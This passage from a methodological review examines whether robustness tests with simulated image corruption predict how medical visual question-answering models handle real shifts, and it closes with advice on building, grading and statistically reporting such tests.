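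With artificial corruption, only the alteration can explain a drop in accuracy, because the clean and altered test sets contain the same patients, questions and answers. Real shifts rarely provide such matched pairs. For example, a blurred scan usually comes from a different patient than the sharp one, and that patient may be harder or easier to diagnose.

### The precedent from everyday photographs

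The best-known evidence that results do not carry over comes from image classifiers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it was made by altering existing images, and natural if it uses only unaltered images. One of their natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test set with new photographs.

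Among 78 ordinary models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A model that does well on the new photographs may therefore just be a good model. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the original test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically reach. If ordinary models that score 80% on the original set usually score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

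Developers had tried to make 86 of the 204 models more robust, for example by training them on altered or attacked images. These techniques often improved robustness to natural shifts little or not at all, and robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. Even then, several of the most accurate models gained only about one or two points on new photographs, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

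The mildest natural shift used neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. Networks trained on attacked images had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another, so some robustness carried over. But these networks were less accurate to begin with, and on the first set their accuracy on the hardest frames averaged 8.5 points below that of comparable ordinary networks.

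Most of these natural shifts involve new scenes and objects, with no particular loss of image quality. The study therefore shows that a remedy can work on corruptions and fail on other kinds of shift, but not that simulated blur is a bad substitute for real blur.

### Seven shifts from three medical datasets

Kahl and colleagues cite this work as a reason to test medical VQA models on realistic shifts. They created seven such shifts by splitting existing datasets so that the training questions lacked something the shifted test questions had. The table gives the closed-question results for LLaVA-Med fine-tuned with (IA)³, but the question counts also include open questions.

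| Dataset | Training data | Shifted test data | Shifted questions | Accuracy, unshifted to shifted | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | CT and MRI | X-ray | 1,779 | 85% to 64% | 0.75 |
| SLAKE | All questions except organ size | Organ size | 56 | 87% to 53% | 0.61 |
| OVQA | Hand, chest and head | Leg | 5,350 | 84% to 75% | 0.90 |
| OVQA | All questions except organ system | Organ system | 237 | 80% to 72% | 0.90 |
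| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Men | Women | 6,120 | 61% to 63% | 1.04 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | White patients | Patients of other ethnicities | 3,713 | 61% to 70% | 1.15 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Patients over 60 | Patients under 40 | 2,076 | 58% to 74% | 1.30 |

For the two SLAKE shifts, Kahl and colleagues also corrupted each unshifted test image with one or more of blur, noise and extra brightness, at three strengths. Another language model, Gemma, rated the open answers from 1 to 5. The next table compares relative robustness under these corruptions and under the realistic shifts.

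| Change to the test set | Trained on CT and MRI, closed | Trained on CT and MRI, open | Trained without size questions, closed | Trained without size questions, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak corruption | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Medium corruption | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Strong corruption | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Realistic shift | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

On closed questions, both realistic shifts hurt performance more than even the strong corruption did. Kahl and colleagues conclude that artificial shifts don't represent the challenges of real ones. The results support a narrower conclusion, that we can't use tests with blur and noise to predict how a model will handle a kind of image or question missing from its fine-tuning data.

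This comparison is between a small change, image corruption, and the two SLAKE shifts, neither of which is mild. Corruption tests whether a model can still do a task it has learned when the image is worse. A model trained on CT and MRI and tested on X-rays has to do a task that its fine-tuning never covered. An X-ray superimposes all the tissue between the source and the detector, while a CT slice shows a single plane, so a trainee who had practised only on CT would struggle too.

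The strong corruption isn't mild either. Its brightness setting ranges from 4.5 to 6. If this number multiplies the pixel values, as is usual in the software Kahl and colleagues used, a factor of 4.5 turns every pixel with a grey level of 57 or more completely white. They don't report having clinicians check that the corrupted images were still readable.

The lowest figure, 0.61, also comes from very few questions. All the published accuracies on closed size questions are consistent with a test of 17 questions, of which the model answered about nine correctly. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 87% to nine out of 17, but the model's true accuracy on such questions could be from about 31% to 74%, which corresponds to a relative robustness between 0.36 and 0.85. On the open size questions, the model did better than it did under medium corruption.

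The X-ray result is based on far more questions, but its two test sets differ in more than the images. A copy of the model trained without images also lost accuracy, from 55% to 47%, so part of the loss must come from differences in the questions and answers. The two sets weren't equally difficult before fine-tuning. The original LLaVA-Med scored 60% on the CT and MRI questions and 31% on the X-ray ones, while LLaVA 1.6, a general model, scored 56% and 75%. It would be fairer to measure the shift by comparing two models on the same X-ray questions, one fine-tuned on data that includes X-rays and one on data that doesn't.

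Kahl and colleagues also swapped the SLAKE shifts, holding out MRI instead of X-rays and questions about position instead of size. The original shifts had hurt closed questions more than open ones, but the swapped shifts hurt open questions more. They attribute this to overlap in the questions. For example, a model trained on questions about which body region a scan shows can answer a similar question about where the organs are, even if it was not trained on that type of question. The measured effect of a realistic shift can thus depend on which similar questions remain in the training set.

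### Shifts of sex, ethnicity and age

The three shifts on MIMIC-CXR-VQA are smaller and closer to what happens when a model moves between clinics. None of them lowered LLaVA-Med's accuracy in the table above. But fine-tuned models averaged only about 61% on the dataset's closed questions without a shift, and Kahl and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for a more accurate model.

Easier images could also hide a real loss in accuracy from the age shift. A model trained only on patients over 60 was 16 points more accurate on patients under 40 than on the older group. Training on the wrong age group is unlikely to have helped, so the younger patients' X-rays were probably easier, perhaps because they show fewer overlapping abnormalities. The model was no more accurate than a copy trained without images when tested on older patients, but 40 points more accurate when tested on younger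 ones.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. LLaVA 1.6 fell from 53% to 33% under the age shift after full fine-tuning, and from 63% to 51% after prompt tuning. These results rule out a general claim that medical VQA models are robust to changes in the patient population.

### Simulated and real degradation

Liu and colleagues tested carry-over more directly by comparing simulated degradation with real degradation, using 2,000 questions about clinical images that were degraded in practice. They ranked models on mildly and severely degraded images, both simulated and real, and the order hardly changed. Only a few models with adjacent ranks swapped places, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-flash.

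A hospital can use scores on simulated damage to choose between models, because the model that scores highest will probably be among the best on real damage. The ranking is much less useful for judging robustness, because a model's rank depends mostly on its accuracy before the damage. In the main MedQ-Deg results, the models' average scores on degraded images ranged from about 42% to at least 70%, while their losses at the heavier level differed by only 5.5 points. Reassigning those losses among the models would leave most of the ranking unchanged.

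Suppose model A scores 70% on clean images and model B scores 50%. Simulated blur lowers their scores to 64% and 46%, and real blur lowers them to 52% and 45%. Comparing only ranks would show perfect agreement between the two kinds of blur, because model A ranks first every time. But model A loses 18 points under real blur and only 6 under simulated blur. Taori and colleagues found this problem in real classifiers, where accuracy on one test set predicted accuracy on another very well but robustness hardly carried over.

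The ranking check also seems to differ from the main test. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 lead in the check, but InternVL3-78B had the highest accuracy at every level of the main test. The check may cover only some of the 40 models or score them differently.

Liu and colleagues also compared the images themselves, using BiomedCLIP to extract features from 2,000 images with simulated degradation and 2,000 with real degradation. They plotted the features with t-SNE, which maps them to two dimensions while keeping most similar images close together. Within each type of imaging, the simulated and real images overlapped heavily.

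The overlap is weak evidence that the damage is realistic. The clearest differences on a map like this are between kinds of imaging, such as CT and endoscopy, so two sets of CT slices may overlap whatever their quality. Plotting clean images as well would have shown whether the map reflects image quality. If the clean images had overlapped just as much, the plot could not be used to judge whether the degradation is realistic.

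### Eye photographs with real artefacts

Cheng and colleagues measured how accurately models detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs with real artefacts. They chose 100 good photographs and 100 poor but still readable ones from DDR, a collection of retinal photographs from 147 Chinese hospitals. Each set had 50 normal and 50 diseased eyes. The poor photographs often had several artefacts at once, while the study's simulated images had one each.

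Most models were less accurate on the poor photographs. MedGemma's accuracy fell the most, by 41% in relative terms. That is at most about 30 percentage points, since the best model scored 73.1% on the good photographs. MedGemma's specificity, the share of normal eyes it correctly called normal, fell by 77.5% in relative terms. The Claude models caught a larger share of diseased eyes on the poor photographs than on the good ones, but were no more accurate overall. The same thing happened on chest X-rays with simulated artefacts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models mistake artefacts for signs of disease.

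MedGemma's loss is comparable in size to the losses under simulated corruption. BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays fell by 38.5% in relative terms under weak simulated noise. But both figures are the worst of several, and they come from different models and kinds of images. The study did not add simulated artefacts to the good-quality retinal photographs, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

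The good and poor photographs also show different eyes. A cataract can blur a retinal photograph, and people with cataracts tend to be older and may have a different mix of retinal disease. The specialists who labelled the poor photographs could see less detail, so some reference answers may be wrong. Some of MedGemma's drop may also have come from its warnings about image quality, which counted as errors. The result makes it more plausible that real artefacts harm models, but it can't confirm that simulations get the size of the harm right.

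### Unusual anatomy in good images

A real shift can also leave image quality unchanged. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of rare anatomical variants and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, and asked simple questions such as how many fingers or kidneys are visible. The rare variants include extra fingers, kidneys fused into a horseshoe shape, and organs in mirror-image positions. Measures of image quality were similar for the two sets.

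Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare variants. Three medical students scored 91.2% on typical anatomy and 83.0% on rare variants, so most of the rare variants were recognisable without specialist training. The models' wrong answers usually described normal anatomy. For patients with a single fused kidney, models counted two kidneys 96% of the time. When Mayer and colleagues told eight models to expect rare cases, accuracy rose by 4 to 14 points for seven of them, but a large gap remained.

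This 43-point gap is far larger than the average losses on degraded images, but the two measure different things, because a sixth finger changes the correct answer and a mild shift does not. The benchmark also includes only questions whose usual answer is wrong for the rare images, so a model that ignored every image and described textbook anatomy would score close to 100% on the typical set and close to zero on the rare one. The gap therefore largely measures how much a model relies on expectation, which also helps models answer questions without seeing the image.

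A corruption test may not reveal this tendency, because blurring an image of a normal hand doesn't change the number of fingers. The table compares six models that appear in both studies. The MedQ-Deg figures are averages over both levels of degradation.

| Model | Drop on degraded images, in points | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 | 89.9% | 25.0% | 64.9 |
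| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 81.0% | 40.0% | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 4.0 | 43.9% | 37.0% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 36.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.6 | 85.9% | 25.1% | 60.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 55.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the least accuracy on degraded images but had the largest gap on rare anatomy. Across the 11 models in both studies, the correlation between the two losses is about −0.1. The losses on degraded images differ so little between models that random error could hide a modest relationship, but there is no sign that a corruption test identifies the models that cope well with unusual anatomy.

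The study also gives another reason to distrust the t-SNE plot. Mayer and colleagues found that image features did not clearly separate typical from rare anatomy, and that the two differed less from each other than body regions did. Two sets of images can look similar in such a comparison even though models answer far more questions correctly on one of them.

### Different hospitals and scanners

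For a hospital buying a model, the most important shift is often the move to its own scanners and patients. There is very little evidence on this. Kahl and colleagues note that robustness tests for vision-language models rarely include realistic shifts, and none of the studies described here compares a medical VQA model's accuracy between hospitals or between scanners. The retinal photographs come from many hospitals, but Cheng and colleagues grouped them by quality and diagnosis rather than by hospital. The X-rays in MIMIC-CXR-VQA all come from one hospital, so its three population shifts don't test a change of hospital.

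A new scanner can alter sharpness, contrast and noise together, and a new hospital may also have different patients and clinicians who ask different questions. Corruption tests cover some of these changes, usually one at a time. Their results could underestimate the combined effect, or overestimate it if the simulated corruption is worse than anything the new scanner produces.

Even a perfectly realistic simulation would not tell a hospital how much accuracy to expect, because that also depends on how many of its images are degraded. Suppose 20% of its images matched the lighter level of MedQ-Deg, 5% matched the heavier level and the rest were clean. With the average losses of 1.2 and 5.8 points, overall accuracy would fall by

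0.20 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 5.8 = 0.53 points

If half of a hospital's images matched the heavier corruption level and the rest were clean, the loss would be 2.9 points. The benchmark's average losses are for degraded images only, so the hospital would have to measure how common such images are in its own data.

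## How should a test for mild shift be built and scored?

A test for mild shift should use the same questions on clean and altered copies of the same images. Specialists should first confirm that they can still answer the questions from the altered copies. The results should include the number of correct answers the model lost and gained, as well as the net drop in accuracy. Average losses on readable medical images are only a few points, and a badly chosen severity level or an unreliable grader can create a false drop of that size.

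### Choosing the changes

A test should use changes that occur in the kind of image being tested. Blur, noise and poor exposure can affect almost any image, but many artefacts occur in only one kind of imaging. The table lists those that Cui and colleagues simulated.

| Kind of image | Simulated artefacts |
|---|---|
| CT | Streaks from metal; cupping, a false darkening towards the centre of the body |
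| MRI | Uneven brightness; ghosting |
| Ultrasound | Acoustic shadows; reverberation, or repeated echoes |
| X-ray | Scatter; wrong exposure; grid patterns |
| OCT | Shadows; blinks; defocus |
| Endoscopy | Glare; bubbles |
| Pathology | Variation in stain colour |

A test needs both general changes and changes specific to one kind of imaging. When Cui and colleagues ranked changes by how much they harmed segmentation models, nine of the top 15 were specific to one kind of imaging, so a test limited to general changes could miss important weaknesses. For question answering, however, the two kinds of blur they tested, both general changes, did the most damage.

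Every test should include resizing, compression and rotation because they can happen to any image after it leaves the scanner. Export software may shrink an image, a viewer may save it as a JPEG, or someone may scan a film slightly crooked. On the general images of MMBench, Saxena and colleagues found that enlarging an image 1.5 times lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 3.8 points for the InternVL3.5 models. Fairly heavy JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 20, lowered it by only 0.3 and 0.6 points. Compression is still worth testing because medical images can depend on finer detail than photographs do, and because a hospital that wants smaller files could use a finding that the loss is near zero.

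The tester should also record the size of the image that reaches the encoder. If a model's software reduces every image to 336 pixels across, shrinking a scan from 1,024 to 512 pixels beforehand may change little, but a model that accepts the full-size scan would lose detail.

The tester should fix the list of changes and their settings before running any model. If the tester kept only the changes that hurt a particular model, the test would become a search for that model's weak points and would no longer estimate average performance.

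### Setting the severity

The hardest decision is how strongly to apply each change. Liu and colleagues had radiologists decide, while Cui and colleagues used a measure of image similarity.

The MedQ-Deg radiologists picked two limits from a continuous range of strengths for each type of degradation, one at which diagnostic features remain intact and one at which diagnosis is difficult but still feasible. The limits for each type are the same for every image, so a setting that is harmless on most images can still hide a small finding on one of them. The radiologists therefore also reviewed the individual image-question pairs and discarded about 8.3%.

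Discarding pairs can substantially lower the measured accuracy drop. Suppose all the discarded pairs had been unreadable, and a model that scored 61.5% on clean images could only guess among four options on those pairs. Keeping them would have added 0.083 × (61.5 − 25) ≈ 3.0 points to its accuracy drop, more than twice the average loss at the lighter level of MedQ-Deg. The true effect would have been smaller, because the radiologists discarded some pairs for other reasons.

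Whether an image is readable also depends on the question. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026), radiologists rate images as diagnostic, screening-only (good enough to find a major lesion but not to characterize it), or non-diagnostic. A screening-only image could stay in a test for the question "Is there a large mass?" but not for "What type of tumour is this?". Non-diagnostic images belong in a separate test of whether models decline to answer.

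The most direct way to check that the altered images are still readable is to have radiologists answer the test questions from them without first seeing the clean ones. A radiologist who has already seen the lesion knows where to look and may judge an unreadable image readable. With 500 questions and ten changes, there are 5,000 altered pairs, which would take one radiologist about 42 hours at 30 seconds each. A random sample of 300 pairs would take two and a half hours, and if none were unreadable, the tester could be 95% confident that the share of unreadable pairs in the full set was below about 1%.

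### What a similarity score misses

Cui and colleagues avoided this work by tuning each change until the altered image reached a set score on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Their lightest level covers scores from 0.90 to 0.98.

This method is easy to run and repeat, and it can adapt the strength of a change to each image. But some changes never reach the heaviest level, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, so an average at that level may leave out changes that are included at lighter levels. The more serious problem is that two altered images can be equally similar to their originals but have lost different amounts of diagnostic information.

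In the earlier example, a lesion of 12 by 12 pixels is painted over in a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels. If the index uses patches of 11 by 11 pixels, one centred on nearly every pixel, there are about 252,000 patches, and only 22 × 22 = 484 of them touch the lesion. Even if all 484 scored zero, the average would be 0.998. The image would be too similar to the original to qualify for the lightest level, although the lesion is gone.

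Faint noise can have the opposite effect. In a perfectly uniform patch, the original has no variation, so adding noise with standard deviation s reduces the index to about

SSIM ≈ C₂ / (s² + C₂)

where C₂ is a constant that is usually about 58.5 for images with 256 grey levels. Noise of five grey levels gives 58.5/83.5 = 0.70. In a patch where the anatomy itself varies with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, the same noise gives 0.97. If half the slice is uniform background and half is anatomy of this kind, the average is about 0.84. Cui and colleagues' scale would put this slice at the second level, even though much of the measured damage is in the empty background.

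Research on image quality describes the same weaknesses in SSIM. *CSIM* (2024), which proposes an alternative index, reports that SSIM misses small local changes against a broad, uniform background. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of work on retinal photographs, adds that the missed changes could be crucial medical details, and that SSIM penalizes a displaced image even when its quality has hardly changed.

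Studies comparing SSIM with radiologists' judgments partly disagree. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024) states that SSIM usually doesn't agree with human readers, and *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) cites two studies in which it tracked their ratings less well than other measures did. In SSIM's favor, *Hardware Acceleration in Portable MRIs* (2025) notes that it is fairly insensitive to uniform changes in brightness, which also matter little to a radiologist. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) describes a competition to reconstruct MRI scans from fewer measurements, in which radiologists agreed with SSIM about the best entry but not about second and third place. The radiologists agreed with each other more when the SSIM scores were further apart.

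The competition result suggests that SSIM can detect large differences in quality among images with the same kind of damage, but it isn't evidence that a rotated image and a blurred image with the same score are equally readable. A sensible compromise is to have radiologists set the limit for each type of change, then use SSIM only to find images where that setting had an unusually strong effect. SSIM can't replace checking individual questions, because it can miss the loss of a lesion.

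### Making sure the correct answer survives

A change can leave an image readable but still alter the correct answer, so the tester has to check each type of change against each type of question. The table lists some combinations to exclude.

| Change | Question it can affect |
|---|---|
| Left-right flip | Which lung is affected? |
| Large rotation | Which organ is rightmost in the picture? |
| Cropping or shifting | How many lesions are visible? |
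| Colour or stain change | What colour is the abnormality? |
| Brightness or contrast change | Is the image overexposed? |
| Simulated motion | Are there motion artefacts? |

It is simpler to leave left-right flips out of a medical test than to correct for them, because swapping "left" and "right" in the answer key doesn't solve every problem. Flipping a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side, as in a rare anatomical condition, so the correct answer to "Is the anatomy normal?" could change too. Many X-rays also carry a letter marking the patient's side, which the flip would reverse.

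In Saxena and colleagues' results on MMBench, a left-right flip changed 9.0% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.9% from wrong to right. Some of the newly wrong answers may have correctly described the flipped image, so items whose correct answer changes with the flip could affect the score substantially.

If the tester removes a question for one change, the comparison for that change must also leave out the question's clean result, so that the clean and altered scores cover the same questions. The tester should decide which questions to remove before seeing any model's answers.

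### Running the questions

Each question should have the same prompt, answer options and option order for the clean and altered images, because a different prompt can change answers by itself. Each question should also start a new conversation, so that the model can't use the clean image when it answers about the altered one. Companies can update commercial models without notice, so it is safer to mix the clean and altered images than to run all the clean ones first.

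Some answers will change even when the image stays the same. If a model samples its answers and gets a question right 80% of the time, the chance that one of two attempts is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Liu and colleagues ran each question three times to measure accuracy. Averaging several runs makes the result steadier, but the tester should also compare runs on the unaltered images to see how many answers change anyway.

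*ModaLens* (2026), a study of models that receive a chest X-ray with its written report, includes a useful rerun. Over 3,199 cases, adding the image to the report and question raised accuracy by 1.8 points in the first run and 1.7 in the second. Overall accuracy was therefore very stable, although individual answers could still have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

In their main tests, Saxena and colleagues always took the model's most probable output instead of sampling. They also fixed the random noise pattern for each image so that every model received the same noisy copy. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it tests only one pattern per image. Repeating part of the test with new patterns would show whether the result depends on the pattern used.

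### Grading open answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade once a script has found the chosen option. Open answers need a grader that recognizes when different words mean the same thing. Kahl and colleagues used the language model Gemma and gave it the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, but not the image. Answers that exactly matched the reference got the top score without going to Gemma, which saved time and avoided some grading errors.

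To check Gemma's grading, five people rated 100 open answers from each of three datasets. Kahl and colleagues chose only answers that didn't exactly match the reference, since exact matches are easy to grade. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order each pair of answers. It is 1 if the order is always the same and −1 if it is always reversed.

Gemma agreed with people better than the best word-matching measure did, by 0.15 on SLAKE and 0.21 on OVQA. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, word matching was better by 0.03 to 0.08. The difference comes from the form of the answers. In OVQA, two answers can share words such as "left" and "fracture" and still describe different injuries. Open answers in MIMIC-CXR-VQA are lists drawn from a fixed set of findings, so counting shared words works well.

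On SLAKE and OVQA, Gemma agreed with the average human rating more closely than the raters agreed with each other. This doesn't show that Gemma grades better than a person, because averaging five ratings removes much of the individual variation. The medical models and Prometheus, a model built for evaluation, were among the worst graders tested. A new test therefore needs its own comparison with human raters.

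For a robustness test, that comparison should include answers to both clean and altered images. A model might add a remark about poor image quality to a correct answer, which could lead the grader to reject it. Suppose 80% of answers are correct in both conditions, but the grader wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers for clean images and 5% of those for altered ones. Measured accuracy would then be 78.4% on clean images and 76% on altered ones, a drop of 2.4 points when there was none. Refusals and replies without a usable answer should have their own count, since a refusal may be an appropriate response or a scripting problem.

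The tester must also decide in advance which ratings count as correct. Four stars on Gemma's five-star scale means correct with minor deviations, so a cut-off at four would be reasonable. This cut-off would also let the tester count lost and gained answers as for closed questions.

### What to report

The basic result is the accuracy drop for every change at every severity level, together with clean accuracy and the no-image baseline. An average over all of them can hide a serious weakness. Saxena and colleagues therefore use additional measures. If Δ(k, s) is the accuracy drop under change k at severity s, then

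worst drop at low severity = the largest Δ(k, low) over all changes k

severe-failure rate = share of all settings where Δ(k, s) > 0.1 × clean accuracy

Results for two models on MMBench show why both the common case and the bad cases matter. For both Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-14B, 88.1% of the light corruptions lowered the score by no more than one point. But the worst light corruption lowered Qwen's score by 7.0 points and InternVL's by 9.5. Across all 133 settings, Qwen failed severely in five (3.8%) and InternVL in 12 (9.0%).

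The threshold for a severe failure depends on clean accuracy, which can make the severe-failure rate misleading. Gemma-3-12B scored 85.3% on the clean images of MMBench, so a severe failure is a drop of more than 8.5 points. It scored 33.0% on MMMU-Pro, where a drop of 3.3 points, or 18 questions out of 532, is enough. Its severe-failure rate was 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, and some of the difference must come from the lower threshold. A medical test could instead set a fixed limit in points, based on how many extra errors would matter in the clinic.

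A test needs to report results for each severity level because harm doesn't always rise with severity. In 30.2% of the cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, at least one step up in severity did less harm than the step before it. Many small reversals could disappear with another sample of 532 questions. Saxena and colleagues say the reversals reflect true model behaviour because their runs were deterministic, but a fixed random seed removes only the variation between runs.

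Ishmam and colleagues propose a measure that is particularly relevant to mild shift. Their first drop is the relative increase in the error rate at the lightest level,

first drop = (E₁ − E₀) / E₀

where E₀ is the clean error rate and E₁ the error rate at level one. They combine this with four other measures into a single robustness score, which is harder to interpret. It rescales each measure according to the lowest and highest values in the comparison, so adding one very fragile model can change every other model's score. The score also ranked ViLT as the most robust model, although its average accuracy on corrupted images was 65.7%, compared with 72.5% for LLaVA-13B. A user who wants the most correct answers would choose LLaVA-13B.

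The report should also count correct answers lost and gained. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on combined changes to images and questions, distinguishes corruption studies, which describe average or extreme performance, from consistency studies, which track each input. A test for mild shift needs to do both. Each percentage also needs a stated denominator. For Qwen3-VL-8B under light glass blur, Saxena and colleagues give the rate of lost answers as 11.7% in one place and 10.6% in another. The figures are consistent if the first is a share of the originally correct answers and the second is a share of all questions.

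### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 500 questions. It gets 400 right on clean images and 385 right after a light blur, with these results for individual questions:

| | Right after blur | Wrong after blur |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean image | 360 | 40 |
| Wrong on clean image | 25 | 75 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, but 40 answers become wrong and 25 become right, so 65 answers (13%) change between right and wrong. The 40 answers that become wrong are 8% of all answers and 10% of those that were originally correct.

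McNemar's test checks whether a net loss like this could easily be chance. It ignores the 435 questions with the same result both times and asks whether losses and gains were equally likely among the rest. If b answers were lost and c were gained, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / 65 = 225/65 ≈ 3.46

This gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that if losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. An exact version of the test, which is safer with small counts, gives about 0.08. Neither is below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

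A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of about 0.1 points to a loss of about 6.1, so the blur could have been harmless or caused a loss that matters. If the same share of answers changed, the test would need about 1,130 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 3 points, and about 10,000 for a drop of 1 point.

The two accuracies should be compared question by question, because both come from the same set of questions. This removes most of the random variation that question difficulty adds to each score. Treating the accuracies as if they came from different sets of questions leaves that variation in and gives a p-value of about 0.25. Readers can't make the question-by-question comparison if a paper publishes only the two totals.

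The 13% figure also needs to be compared with a second run on the clean images. Suppose that run loses 22 correct answers and gains 22. Then 44 answers change without any blur, so the blur accounts for only about 21 of the 65 changes. If the model's output is deterministic, the two clean runs will be identical and all 65 changes come from the blur. Even then, the number of changed answers doesn't show how well the model reads images. In *ModaLens*, replacing the X-ray with a blank image left 195 of 200 answers unchanged, presumably because the model could still use the written report.

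### Questions that share an image and tests of many changes

McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, which is often untrue in medical VQA. SLAKE has about 22 questions per image, and a blur that degrades the encoder's output may affect several of them at once. Suppose the 500 questions came from 50 images, with ten questions each, and the changes within an image had a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the net loss would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The test statistic would shrink to 3.46/1.9 ≈ 1.8, and the p-value would rise to about 0.18. A tester can account for this by resampling whole images, with all their questions, when estimating the uncertainty.

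Testing many changes also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 changes have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. If 65 answers changed, at least 45 would have to go from right to wrong, and at most 20 from wrong to right, to meet this threshold. That is a net drop of at least 5 points. The result for light blur in the example is far from meeting the threshold.

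The worst drop is especially likely to mislead. In the example, chance gives each drop a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If 20 harmless changes had independent results, the largest drop would average about 3 points, the same as the drop from the light blur. The exact figure would differ because the changes are all compared with the same clean answers, which makes their results partly dependent. A tester can get a fair estimate by using half the images to find the most harmful change and the other half to measure its effect.

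Strict correction also makes real effects easier to miss. A good plan is to choose one main result in advance, such as the average drop over all mild changes, and test it without a correction. The results for individual changes can show where to look next, but any claim that one of them is harmful should have a corrected p-value.

### A checklist for published claims

- Did specialists check that the altered images were still readable for the questions asked?
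- Could any of the changes have altered the correct answer?
- Did the model get the same questions and prompts for the clean and altered images, and how many answers changed when the clean test was repeated?
- Is the loss in percentage points or in relative percent, and what were the clean accuracy and the no-image baseline?
- How many answers did the model lose, and how many did it gain?
- How did the study count refusals, and did people check the automatic grader on both clean and altered images?
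- Is the headline figure an average or the worst of many results?
- Does the stated uncertainty allow for several questions about the same image?
- Does the claim extend to real scans or other hospitals when the test covered only simulated changes?
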